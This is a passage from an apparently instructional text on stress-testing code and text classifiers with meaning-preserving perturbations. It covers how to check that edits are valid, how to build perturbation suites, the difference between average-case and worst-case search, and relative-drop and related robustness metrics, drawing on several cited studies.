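The remaining checks examine the edited code. A parser checks whether it follows the language's grammar. A compiler also checks names, types, unreachable statements and exceptions. Finally, the tester can run the original and edited programs on the same inputs and compare their behavior (differential execution). The table shows how these three checks apply to the faults above and to the renaming from `cost` to `total` in the previous section.

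| Fault | Parser | Compiler | Running both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement inside `while (false)` | Misses it | Finds it | Not possible |
| Unhandled exception | Misses it | Finds it | Not possible |
| Loop variable out of scope | Misses it | Finds it, unless another `i` is in scope | May find it if the code compiles |
| `continue` skips the update | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if an input reaches `continue` |
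| New name captures a field | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the output depends on the field |

Xu and colleagues used all four checks in their study of clone detectors. They applied a combination of 51 perturbations to each program and reparsed the code after every edit. Where they had complete programs, they compiled both versions, ran them on up to six inputs, and compared the exit status, printed output and any files written. They kept an input only if the original program finished normally on it and behaved the same way each time.

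| | Google Code Jam (Java) | OJClone (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that compiled, out of those checked | 557 of 557 | 2,655 of 2,655 |
| Programs selected for running | 557 | 1,000 |
| Programs compared | 383 | 782 |
| Valid inputs | 1,821 | 3,461 |
| Differences in behaviour | 0 | 0 |

This is much stronger evidence than a manual check of 20 functions. With no differences in 383 programs, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar variants contain a fault that such inputs would reveal. But each program ran on only four or five valid inputs on average, and the faulty loop above would pass if none of them contained a negative number. The figures also leave out 174 of the Java programs and 218 of the C programs selected for running, presumably because none of their inputs met the conditions.

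### Functions without their surroundings

Many datasets contain single functions that don't compile or run on their own. The third dataset in the clone study, BigCloneBench, consists of Java methods without their surrounding classes. Xu and colleagues changed 5,742 of these methods and could check the results only by parsing them. As the table shows, a parser misses all five faults.

Missing context also makes it harder to check whether a perturbation can be applied safely. Swapping the two sides of `a + b` is harmless if both are integers, but if they are strings, Java joins them, and the swap turns "ab" into "ba". When `a` and `b` are fields declared outside the method, the tool may be unable to determine their types.

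A tester who has only code fragments can limit the suite to edits that depend on little outside the function, such as renaming a local variable or declaring an unused one. Even these edits are not completely safe in C, because a macro defined in another file can refer to a local variable by name.

A more thorough option is to put the perturbed function back into its project, compile the project and run its tests. This could be done with the Devign dataset, which gives the commit each function came from. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, used these commits to find the patched versions of vulnerable functions. Running the project's tests takes far more work than editing text, but it would check the perturbation's validity instead of assuming it.

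### Same behaviour, different label

Even a perfect check of behaviour doesn't settle whether the label is still right. Risse and Böhme define a "semantic preserving" edit *t* through the label alone. If *g*(*c*) is the true label of a function *c*, the edit must satisfy this equation for every function in the dataset:

*g*(*t*(*c*)) = *g*(*c*)

A label-preserving perturbation can change some of a program's behaviour, as long as the label stays correct. One such edit reorders a function's parameters. Existing calls would then pass their arguments in the wrong order, but a buffer overflow inside the function would still be there. The edit is therefore acceptable for testing a vulnerability detector, but it would be a fault in a test of program repair.

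A perturbation that preserves a program's meaning can still change its label, which is easy to overlook. Clone researchers call two pieces of code a Type-1 clone if they differ only in comments, whitespace and layout, and a Type-2 clone if names, types or literal values differ too. Renaming the variables in one half of a Type-1 pair therefore makes it a Type-2 pair. This changes the label if the classifier predicts the type of clone, but not if it only predicts whether the two pieces are clones. Similarly, renaming `customerAge` to `VAR_0` doesn't change what a program does, but it can change the label if the classifier predicts whether code is readable.

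Perturbations preserve the label less clearly in authorship classification. Two of the four projects that Hort and colleagues drew on, RoPGen and CodeImitator, come from research on identifying programmers by their style. Rewriting code in someone else's style doesn't change who wrote the original, so in one sense the label is still correct. But an authorship classifier is supposed to use style as evidence, so a drop in its score when that evidence is removed is not a sign that it relied on a spurious cue.

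Flaky tests raise a different problem, because their labels can depend on timing. *NeuroFlake* illustrates renaming with a time-dependent test that passes only if one loop takes more than ten times as long as a second one. Adding a print statement to the second loop slows it, so the test will fail more often, even though the statement doesn't modify any of the test's values. The same print statement before the first measurement would probably be harmless.

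Differential execution helps little with flaky tests. Xu and colleagues kept only inputs on which the original code behaved consistently, which a flaky test by definition does not do. A tester would have to run both versions many times and compare how often they fail. A test that fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing 100 runs in a row. Using only perturbations that add no running code, such as renaming and unreachable branches, takes less computation.

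### Checking meaning in text

Unlike programs, sentences cannot be run to see whether they do the same thing, so testers usually ask only whether the correct answer for the task would stay the same. Swapping place names in airline tweets, as in the CheckList test, does not change the correct answer for a sentiment classifier, but it would for a classifier that predicts where the writer is travelling. Similarly, typing errors should not affect a message's topic, but they do affect the label if the task is to find spelling mistakes.

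This criterion requires a judgement about every combination of perturbation and task. Some researchers instead try to measure whether the general meaning survives. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool from IBM Research with 68 text perturbations, including typing errors, layout changes and paraphrases. To check them, Tran used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to classify 313 pairs of original and perturbed texts by whether both texts had the same meaning.

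| Perturbations | Share judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Layout, equivalent notation, added spaces or quotation marks at the ends | 1.00 |
| Changes to words, such as typing errors and synonyms | 0.74 |
| Average for all perturbations meant to keep the meaning | 0.67 |
| Average for perturbations that change the content | 0.15 |

A judge that always answered "same" would also give high scores, so the last row is an important control. Tran also measured how many characters each perturbation changed, because a high score means little if the text has hardly changed. The checks revealed two defects in the tool, which Tran corrected.

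The scores are rough because they rest on only six original texts, and Tran presents them as a demonstration rather than a ranking of perturbations. The judge can also be wrong in both directions. It accepted an example that turns "What is the capital of France" into a different question, beginning "Why did the capital of France". It gave low scores to changes such as replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, although a person reads the same words. Tran expected those low scores, but they suggest that a language model used as a judge may be vulnerable to the same perturbations as the model under test. When the result of a stress test matters, people should check at least a sample of the pairs.

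### Should perturbed inputs look natural?

An input can be valid, with the right label, and still look like nothing a person would write. Risse and Böhme tested for this by measuring how predictable their perturbed code was. They used a simple model that estimates the probability of each token from the token before it, based on the training data. The cross-entropy of a function is its average surprise per token:

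*H* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log₂ *p*(*wᵢ* | *wᵢ*₋₁)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *wᵢ* is the *i*-th token. Lower cross-entropy means more predictable code, which Risse and Böhme treat as more natural. Their paper concludes that the perturbations did not make the code less natural, but its appendix shows that replacing parameter names with random tokens did. All the other perturbations left cross-entropy about the same as for the original functions or lowered it.

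A low average surprise per token is weak evidence that a function is natural, because the measure considers only neighbouring tokens and averages over the whole function. Suppose a function has 100 tokens that average 5 bits of surprise, and a tester adds a dead block of 20 common tokens that average 2 bits. The average falls to (500 + 40) / 120 = 4.5 bits, so the function counts as more natural even if no programmer would have put that block there.

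Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether perturbed inputs are realistic. Risse and Böhme argue that vulnerability detectors are meant for real code, so perturbed code should look as if it could occur in real software. Tran similarly marks a perturbation as suitable for robustness tests only if a real user could produce it. *NeuroFlake* concedes that its edits may differ from what developers do when they reorganise code, but defends them as strict tests of whether a classifier relies on shortcuts.

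Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the result. Unnatural inputs are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on next year's code. But to test whether the classifier reacts to a particular word, a tester can use an odd-looking block that contains the word, provided they compare it with an equally odd block that doesn't. The vulnerability study made roughly this comparison and found that misleading library calls reduced performance far more than random dead code did, so oddness alone is unlikely to explain its result.

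Making dead code look more natural can make it harder to recognize as dead. Programmers do write `if (DEBUG)` blocks, so one would look more ordinary than an `if (false)` block. But the line that sets `DEBUG` to false is usually outside the function. If the classifier's input is only the function, nothing in that input shows that the block never runs, and a changed prediction could be reasonable.

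## Building and applying a suite of perturbations

A classifier that withstands renaming may still fail when dead code is inserted, so testers usually combine several perturbations into a suite. They then decide how many places to change in each input, in what order to make the changes, and whether to fix the edits in advance or search for ones that mislead the classifier. Some of these decisions can change the measured drop by tens of points.

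The clone-detection study by Xu and colleagues directly compares many of these choices across 14 detectors and three benchmarks: BigCloneBench, Google Code Jam and OJClone. Ten are trained classifiers that represent code as a sequence of tokens, a syntax tree or a graph. The other four detectors are language models that receive both programs in a prompt.

### Sorting 51 perturbations

Xu and colleagues sorted their 51 perturbations by code level, target and edit category. Nine work on single words, 20 on statements and 22 on control structures. The seven targets are identifiers, constants, expressions, declarations, ordinary statements, conditionals and loops. The edit category describes what happens to the target:

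| Category | What the edit does | Example | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Changes the order of existing parts | `a+b` → `b+a` | 4 |
| Redundancy | Inserts or deletes parts that have no effect | `5` → `5+0` | 12 |
| Replacement | Rewrites the code in any other way | `a<b` → `b>a` | 35 |

Dead code is a form of redundancy, and renaming is a form of replacement. Perturbations with the same target and category form a family, such as loop replacement. Each member is a different construction. The suite doesn't change function interfaces, library calls or algorithms, so it is a poor test of reliance on library calls.

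Each test example is a pair of programs. The researchers perturbed only the second program, because inserting the same dead code into both could have made them look more alike. They left the training data, the trained detectors and the decision thresholds unchanged.

Twenty-five combinations of trained detector and dataset started with an F1 above 90%. Under all 51 perturbations together, 21 of them lost at least 10 percentage points, and the other four lost between 7.25 and 8.89 points. CodeBERT fell from 94.06% to 19.89% on Google Code Jam but only from 94.03% to 78.49% on BigCloneBench, so a model's robustness to the same suite can vary widely between datasets.

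### Coverage

A perturbation can change only the inputs that contain something it applies to. Converting `switch` statements, for example, leaves most functions untouched. Coverage is the share of test inputs that a perturbation changes, and low coverage can hide a serious weakness. If a perturbation changes 5% of the inputs and lowers accuracy on those by 60 points, accuracy on the full test set falls by only 3 points.

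The full clone-detection suite changed between 94% and 100% of the pairs in each evaluation. On OJClone, CodeBERT lost 46.77 points over all pairs and 49.18 over the affected pairs. The full-set figure measures how much the benchmark score would fall, while the affected-only figure is better for comparing perturbations that apply to different numbers of inputs.

An affected-only comparison needs a clean score from the same inputs. In a study of method-name prediction by Rabin and colleagues, code2vec had an F1 of 37.65% over all the original methods in the largest dataset. After the researchers converted `switch` statements to `if` statements, its F1 on the converted methods was 62.60%. This score was higher because code2vec was unusually good at naming the fewer than 3% of methods that contained a suitable `switch`. On these methods, the conversion changed 5.63% of predictions from correct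 to wrong and 4.09% from wrong to correct, so the share of correct names fell by about 1.5 points.

### How much of each input to change

If a method has four variables, a tester can rename them one at a time (single-place application), which gives four perturbed versions, or all together (all-place application), which gives one. Single-place application measures sensitivity to a small edit that a programmer might casually make. All-place application is a better test of whether the classifier works without the original names.

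Rabin and colleagues compared the two and found that all-place changes altered more predictions for code2vec and code2seq, but made little difference for GGNN, the network that also uses data flow. They then renamed a random share of the variables in methods that had at least four. The table shows the share of predictions that changed on the largest dataset:

| Variables renamed | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
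|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45.62% | 43.23% | 33.37% |
| 50% | 53.32% | 53.99% | 35.75% |
| 75% | 56.98% | 58.83% | 34.59% |

Renaming three times as many variables raised the figure for code2vec by only a quarter, because much of the effect comes from the first few renamings.

Single-place results also give more weight to inputs with more places to change. In the smallest dataset, 31,113 methods produced 123,123 renamed versions, so a method with ten variables counted ten times. Longer methods tend to have more variables, and code2vec and code2seq changed their predictions more often on longer methods. This weighting probably makes those two networks look more fragile than they would if every method counted once.

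Some perturbations have no maximum amount. A tester can always insert another unused variable, for example, so the number of edits has to be set some other way. Xu and colleagues applied eight such perturbations in four rounds, making one edit per round at each suitable place in the original program. On Google Code Jam, inserting unused declarations lowered the trained detectors' scores by a median of 1.93 points after one round and 27.05 after four, so testing only one round would have made this perturbation look almost harmless.

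Other losses level off. On BigCloneBench, inserting computations lowered the performance of ASTNN, a detector that works on syntax trees, mostly in the first round. Its performance barely changed after that, while CodeBERT's F1 kept falling. The effect of one round is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of four.

### Severity ladders

A severity ladder applies the same type of perturbation at several strengths. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) built five-level ladders for 100 school mathematics problems. Golsefid tested language models that calculate an answer, but the method would also work for classifiers.

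A language model wrote the perturbed problems, and the strength it was asked for was not always the strength it delivered. For most types of perturbation, Golsefid therefore assigned the level afterwards, from the share of the text that had changed:

magnitude = 1 − 2*M* / *T*

Here *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. A paraphrase requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. Of the 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed the automatic checks.

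The collapse point is the lowest level of the ladder at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's clean accuracy. GPT-4o mini answered 89.3% of the original problems correctly, so its threshold was 71.4%. Its accuracy fell below this at level 1 with irrelevant sentences and at level 3 with extra background, but never with paraphrasing. A single average over all levels would hide these differences.

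Each perturbation type has its own cut-off values, so levels are not comparable between types. A level 3 paraphrase is not necessarily as severe as level 3 padding. Golsefid's combined curve is even harder to interpret because one of the seven types makes the problem unanswerable, which changes the correct response, and its hardest version is at level 5. The steep fall in overall accuracy at that level comes largely from those questions, so it is a poor measure of robustness to label-preserving changes. A suite that includes both label-preserving and label-changing tests should report them separately.

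### Order and random draws

When a tester applies several perturbations to one program, each edit changes what the next one has to work with. Suppose a suite inserts a decoy variable called `sleep` and also renames every variable to a placeholder:

```java
// Decoy inserted, then variables renamed
if (false) { int VAR_1 = 0; }

// Variables renamed, then decoy inserted
if (false) { int sleep = 0; }
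```

In the first version the renaming has removed the decoy, so the test no longer checks for reliance on the word "sleep".

The problem is worse in Xu and colleagues' suite of 51 perturbations, which includes opposites, such as turning `5` into `5+0` and `5+0` into `5`. Their tool applies the perturbations in seven phases. In order, it deletes redundant code, contracts longer expressions, reorders code, converts structures such as loops, expands expressions, renames identifiers and inserts dead code. It skips any edit that would undo an earlier one at the same place. It also inserts code only at places that existed before this last phase began, because each inserted block would otherwise create more places to insert code.

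This order is sensible, but the study used no other, so its results don't show how much the losses would change under a different one.

Perturbation tools also make random choices, such as which new name to use. To check whether these choices mattered, the researchers generated the whole suite three times with different random seeds. F1 fell in all three versions for each of the 27 combinations of trained detector and dataset that they evaluated in full. The largest standard deviation of the drop in F1 was 2.80 points, for a detector that lost about 43 points, so these random choices can't explain the large drops.

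The choice of draw can matter when the loss is small. One prompted detector gained 0.31 points on BigCloneBench in one draw but lost 1.58 points on average over all three. Only the edits vary between draws, so the draws can't be used to estimate how much the loss would vary if someone retrained the detectors or collected different test programs.

### Type matters more than quantity

A suite with more perturbations, or more edits per program, is not necessarily a harder test. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT lost the following amounts of F1 when the researchers applied one category at a time:

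| Perturbations applied | Number in the group | Loss in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 4 | 0.12 |
| Replacement | 35 | 28.96 |
| Redundancy | 12 | 74.27 |
| All | 51 | 74.17 |

The 12 redundancy perturbations alone reduced performance as much as the complete suite. The losses for the separate categories add up to more than CodeBERT's original score, so they can't be independent contributions to the total. Reordering had a tiny effect even though it changed 90.36% of the programs. Across trained detectors, it changed F1 by less than one point in 27 of 29 evaluations.

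These groups differ in both the number and the type of edits. Two kinds of insertion, each applied for four rounds on Google Code Jam, allow a closer comparison. One adds a small computation whose result is never used, such as `int t=0; t++;`. The other adds a branch that never runs, such as `if(false){int t=0;}`. Both changed about 99.7% of the programs, made about 118 edits per program and left the code about 4.35 times as long. The median loss across the trained detectors was 70.34 points for the computations and 48.39 for the branches.

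Coverage, edit count and length were nearly equal, so most of the 22-point gap must come from what the tester inserted. The comparison doesn't identify which feature of the inserted code was responsible. Some detectors also cut off part of a program at this length, so neither figure measures the effect of dead code alone.

The ranking of perturbation types varies. In the study by Rabin and colleagues, swapping two independent statements changed 65% of code2vec's predictions, more than any other perturbation, while renaming one variable changed 45%. The methods tested may explain part of this difference, since only methods with at least two independent statements qualify for swapping, and longer methods were more fragile. But for GGNN, swapping statements changed the fewest predictions of all six perturbations, so the ranking also depends on the network.

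A tester also cannot predict a classifier's weak point from its general design. CodeBERT, Mamba and CC2Vec all read code as tokens, but on Google Code Jam, changes to loops reduced CodeBERT's performance the most, changes to constants reduced Mamba's the most, and changes to ordinary statements reduced CC2Vec's the most. On OJClone, changes to constants caused the largest drop for all nine trained detectors with results. CodeBERT lost 24.66 points there from edits such as writing `5` as `2+3`. A suite limited to variable names and dead code would have missed these weaknesses.

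### One type, several constructions

Two constructions of the same type can also give different results. To isolate this effect, Xu and colleagues compared pairs of constructions applied at the same places in the same programs, with the same number of edits. In one pair, the first construction converted `for` loops to `while` loops and the second converted them to `do-while` loops.

For CodeBERT on Google Code Jam, the two conversions cost 0.90 and 1.06 points of F1, which looks like the same result twice. The researchers then listed the pairs of programs that CodeBERT had classified correctly before each conversion and wrongly after it. They compared the two lists using the Jaccard overlap:

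*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets of new errors. The overlap is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For CodeBERT it was 0.38. If each conversion had caused 100 new errors, about 55 would have been common to both and about 45 unique to each. A tester who used only one construction would have estimated the size of the drop well but missed many of the inputs on which the classifier can fail.

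A second way to build the same perturbation doesn't always add information. Two ways of turning `if` into `switch` gave identical scores and errors for all four trained detectors in the comparison, on all three datasets. ASTNN also made exactly the same new errors under both conversions of `for` loops, even though each conversion lowered its score by 69.79 points on Google Code Jam.

That is more than the 64.23 points ASTNN lost under all 51 perturbations together. Part of a suite can therefore cause a larger drop than the whole suite, so testers should also run important perturbations separately.

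Broad labels can be misleading for CodeBERT too. On this dataset it was most sensitive to loop perturbations, yet converting `for` loops lowered its performance by only about one point. Most of its loss probably came from other loop perturbations, such as inserting empty loops, so reporting that CodeBERT is "sensitive to loops" would suggest the wrong weakness.

### Edits fixed in advance and edits found by search

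Xu and colleagues generated all their perturbed programs without looking at any detector's predictions. This is average-case testing: the tester sets a rule for making edits and measures the average result. Worst-case testing asks whether any allowed edit makes the classifier fail. For a set of allowed edits *T* and inputs *xᵢ* with correct labels *yᵢ*, the two accuracies are:

average case = the mean over *i* of the probability that *f*(*t*(*xᵢ*)) = *yᵢ*, with *t* drawn at random from *T*

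worst case = the share of inputs for which *f*(*t*(*xᵢ*)) = *yᵢ* for every *t* in *T*

The gap between average and worst-case performance can be large even if each edit rarely makes the model fail, as in the ReCode tests, where a model got credit for a problem only if it solved all five random-string versions.

Real suites allow too many combinations of perturbations to try them all. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) represents each program as a row of bits, one for each place that a perturbation could change. The paper's example program has 45 such places, so it has 2⁴⁵ versions, or about 35 trillion.

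They compared four ways of choosing among these versions for 52,000 programs. Setting the bits at random took 0.88 hours. A method that learned from a clone detector's outputs took 168 hours. The other two methods searched, without using a detector, for versions whose text differed most from the original or whose code was least predictable. These can produce difficult inputs, but they don't search for any particular classifier's worst case.

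Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, compared guided and unguided searches for variable names that change a model's predictions. They tested three code models on four tasks. In one comparison, where every method used random strings as new names, the unguided search changed 26.19% of the initially correct predictions and needed an average of 824 queries to the model. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging sets of names, changed 53.22% but needed an average of 128,656 queries.

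The unguided method also made many attempts per program, so even the lower figure is not an average-case result. The benefit of guidance also depended on the task. It raised the share of changed predictions from 33.97% to 71.12% for vulnerability detection, but only from 2.35% to 5.64% for clone detection.

A worst-case result applies only to the edits available to the search. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang, 2020) makes this explicit by defining a *k*-adversary, which may apply a sequence of *k* perturbations from a fixed set. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of set matters. Its search applies every available perturbation to a program, discards versions that fail the program's unit tests, keeps the five that the clone detector rates as least similar to the original, and repeats this ten times.

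Each run of the search used a different set of perturbations. The first used the ReCode project's implementations of four common types, including variable renaming and loop conversion. In the others, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the implementations, first for the same four types and then for 20 new ones. The table gives the average distance between the original program and the worst version found. A distance of 0 means the detector classifies the two as clones, and 1 means it does not.

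| Detector | Four types, ReCode | Four types, Gemini | Four types, five Gemini versions of each | 20 new types, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Arctic Embed M | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

Arctic Embed M looks almost perfectly robust in the first column and almost completely fragile in the last. A failed search therefore shows only that this search found nothing with these edits. The new types are also far from everyday programming. Few developers would accidentally write anything like "Exponential Base Conversion with Dynamic Radix Chaining", for example. Hooda and colleagues also generated 20 candidate implementations of each type and kept the one that behaved correctly and affected the detector most, so the Gemini columns are skewed towards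 damaging implementations.

The same paper proposes a way to check whether a suite is varied enough. Let *D*(*T*) be the largest distance, according to the detector, between any two versions of a program that the suite *T* can produce in a given number of steps. The diversity of the suite is:

Δ(*T*) = *D*(*T*) / average of *D*(*T* without *t*), taken over every perturbation *t* in *T*

A value near 1 means that removing one perturbation makes little difference. For CodeBERT, diversity fell quickly as the researchers added more implementations of the four common types, and going from 12 to 16 implementations hardly strengthened the suite. A suite of twenty different types remained diverse. A tester with limited time should therefore usually add a new type before adding a fifth version of an old one.

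To measure how a vulnerability detector copes with ordinary differences in coding style, a team should use an average-case test, with a set of realistic edits fixed in advance. It needs a worst-case test, which searches for edits that fool the detector, if it wants to know whether an attacker could hide a flaw by rewriting the code. Fixed edits also make classifiers easier to compare, since they all receive the same inputs. A guided search gives each classifier different inputs, and its result depends on how many queries the tester allows.

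The opposite-class names and calls in the vulnerability study fall between the two, because the researchers chose them without using the detectors' predictions. The FlakyLens test, which based its decoys on the classifier's attribution scores, came closer to the worst case.

### What to report about a suite

The review by Asgari and colleagues found papers that don't explain how they applied their perturbations at all. A short record for each perturbation would prevent this. Here is one for the toy flaky-test classifier from the first section, with invented details where that example gave none:

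| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construction | `if (false) { int sleep = 0; }` |
| Place and amount | First statement of each test, one insertion |
| Coverage | 100 of 100 tests |
| Change in length | Median increase of 20% |
| Order and random draws | Applied alone, with no random choices |
| How the edit was chosen | Word frequent in flaky training tests, no predictions consulted |
| Validity checks | All 100 edited tests compiled |
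| Accuracy | 85% before, 20% after |
| Changed predictions | 70 from correct to wrong, 5 from wrong to correct |

The record should also include the number of queries and the stopping rule if the edits come from a search, and the number of draws and the spread of the results if the tool makes random choices. Asgari and colleagues also recommend reporting confidence intervals and publishing the perturbed inputs and raw predictions. Others can then test a new classifier on the same inputs and check whether two constructions that cause equal drops also cause the same errors.

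## How the relative drop is computed and why it is reported

A stress test gives two scores for the same classifier: the clean score *S*₀ on the original inputs and the perturbed score *S*ₜ on the inputs changed by a perturbation *t*. Researchers express the difference in two ways:

absolute drop: *A* = *S*₀ − *S*ₜ

relative drop: *R* = (*S*₀ − *S*ₜ) / *S*₀

If accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, the absolute drop is 5 percentage points and the relative drop is 6.25%. The phrase "accuracy fell by 5%" is ambiguous because it could also mean a fall from 80% to 76%. The distinction matters more at low scores. A fall from 20% to 15% is also 5 points, but the relative drop is 25%.

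*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) calls the relative drop the Performance Drop Rate, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) calls it the Relative Adversarial Accuracy Drop. The value is negative when the perturbation raises the score, although the second paper states that it always lies between 0 and 1. For example, GPT-J-6B solved 17.6% of the MBPP problems before renaming and 20.7% after, a relative drop of about −18%.

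### Why testers divide by the clean score

The usual reason for reporting the relative drop is that models start from different clean scores. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 60% to 55%. Both lose 5 points, but the relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, also argues against treating equal absolute drops as equivalent.

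Clean scores also differ between datasets. In the vulnerability study, names typical of the opposite class lowered UniXcoder's F1 on Devign from 0.63 to 0.52 and GraphCodeBERT's F1 on BigVul from 0.37 to 0.26. Both lost 0.11, which was 17% of UniXcoder's clean score and 30% of GraphCodeBERT's. Dividing by the clean score also removes the unit, so a drop in F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is easier to compare with a drop in accuracy in percent.

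The perturbed score alone is a poor measure of robustness because it depends on both how well the model did originally and how much the perturbation changes its performance. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that search a codebase for a vulnerability and write an input that triggers it. The researchers rewrote the code in ways programmers often do, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function. They then ran the project's tests and checked that the vulnerability was still there.

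| Agent and rewriting | Original success | Success after rewriting | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, average over all types | 63.3% | 36.8% | 26.5 points | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code, worst single type | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7 points | 100% |

The first agent has the larger absolute drop, even though the second agent's success rate fell to zero. The first agent did better on the rewritten code than the second did on the original code, which reflects its greater ability rather than its stability.

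Dividing by the clean score is a choice, and dividing by the clean error rate, which is also reasonable, can reverse a ranking. In the example from *Too Big to Fool*, the stronger model's error rate rises from 20% to 25%, an increase of one quarter, while the weaker model's rises from 40% to 45%, an increase of one eighth. The stronger model therefore ranks as less robust by this measure, even though the weaker model lost a larger share of its correct answers.

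### What a relative drop in accuracy counts

For accuracy, the relative drop has a simple interpretation in terms of individual predictions. Suppose a classifier gets *c* of *N* original inputs right. A perturbation turns *b* correct predictions into wrong ones and *g* wrong predictions into correct ones. The clean accuracy is *c*/*N* and the perturbed accuracy is (*c* − *b* + *g*)/*N*, so:

*R* = (*b* − *g*) / *c*

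The relative drop is therefore a net figure, and gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. *XYEval* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to misleading advice, avoids this by also computing the drop over only the tasks that the model solved without the advice. For tasks scored as pass or fail, this gives *b*/*c*, the share of those tasks that the model fails once it gets the advice.

The toy "sleep" classifier from the first section shows how far these measures can differ. It got 85 of 100 original tests right.

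| | "sleep" renamed away | "sleep" added in dead code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to wrong (*b*) | 15 | 70 |
| Wrong to correct (*g*) | 10 | 5 |
| Relative drop, (*b* − *g*)/*c* | 5.9% | 76.5% |
| Drop on solved inputs only, *b*/*c* | 17.6% | 82.4% |
| All changes in correctness, (*b* + *g*)/*N* | 25% | 75% |

Under renaming, the relative drop was only 5.9%, even though the classifier lost more than a sixth of its correct answers. The solved-only figure can never show an improvement. It would also be large for a classifier that changes predictions at random, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

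The choice of metric sometimes matters less. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports similar trends across several measures of robustness, including the Performance Drop Rate.

The formula with *b* and *g* doesn't work for F1 because F1 is not a share of all predictions. The toy classifier's macro-F1 falls from 0.785 to 0.444 under renaming, a relative drop of 43%, compared with 5.9% for accuracy. Both figures come from the same 100 predictions.

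### The three measures in ReCode

ReCode, the benchmark for models that write code, reports the perturbed score, the relative drop and the total number of changes separately. Wang and colleagues make *s* randomly perturbed versions of each problem. When the model gets one attempt at each version, the measures are:

Robust Pass = problems solved in all *s* versions / *N*

Robust Drop = (Pass − Robust Pass) / Pass

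Robust Relative = (*RC*⁻ + *RC*⁺) / *N*

Pass is the share of original problems that the model solved. *RC*⁻ is the number of problems that it solved originally but failed in at least one perturbed version, and *RC*⁺ is the number that it failed originally but solved in at least one perturbed version. Despite its name, Robust Relative divides by the number of problems rather than by the clean score.

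There is also a general form for *n* attempts per version, of which *k* count:

Robust Pass@*k* = average over problems of [1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and *r* is the number of attempts in which the model solved all *s* versions. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts chosen at random include none of those *r*, so the expression in brackets is the probability that they include at least one.

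Renaming functions, for example from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`, shows why Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and the 164 problems in HumanEval.

| | CodeGen-6B-mono | InCoder-6B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved originally | 43 | 25 |
| Solved in every perturbed version | 24 | 16 |
| Robust Pass | 14.6% | 9.8% |
| Robust Drop | 44.2% | 36.0% |
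| Robust Relative | 18.9% | 9.8% |

CodeGen still solves more problems after the changes, so it is the better choice for someone who expects varied function names. But it also loses a larger share of its original successes. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models may get part of their higher clean score from spurious features of the data. That is possible, but the figures don't establish it, because the additional problems CodeGen solves may be harder, and their solutions easier to disrupt.

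Robust Drop equals the ordinary relative drop only when *s* is 1. With more versions, it also penalises ordinary inconsistency, so a Robust Drop of 44% is not comparable with a relative drop of 44% from a study that perturbed each input once. The same caution applies to *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), which uses the same measures as ReCode.

### An older meaning of "relative"

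Image recognition has a well-known measure with a similar name but a different denominator. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of test images degraded by 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Some corruptions make images much harder to recognise than others, so the paper compares each classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, an older neural network.

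Let *E*(*s*, *c*) be a classifier's error rate under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *E*(clean) its error rate on the original images. With sums over the five severities, the two measures are:

Corruption Error = Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

Relative Corruption Error = Σ [*E*(*s*, *c*) − *E*(clean)] / Σ [*E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*) − *E*_AlexNet(clean)]

The second formula divides one classifier's absolute drop by another's. It never divides by the classifier's own clean score, so it can disagree with *R*, as in this invented example with one corruption at one severity:

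| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption Error | Relative Corruption Error | *R* for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 40% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Newer network | 20% | 50% | 71% | 100% | 37.5% |

Both networks lose 30 points, so the Relative Corruption Error shows no improvement. The relative drop is smaller for the newer network because it started with a higher accuracy.

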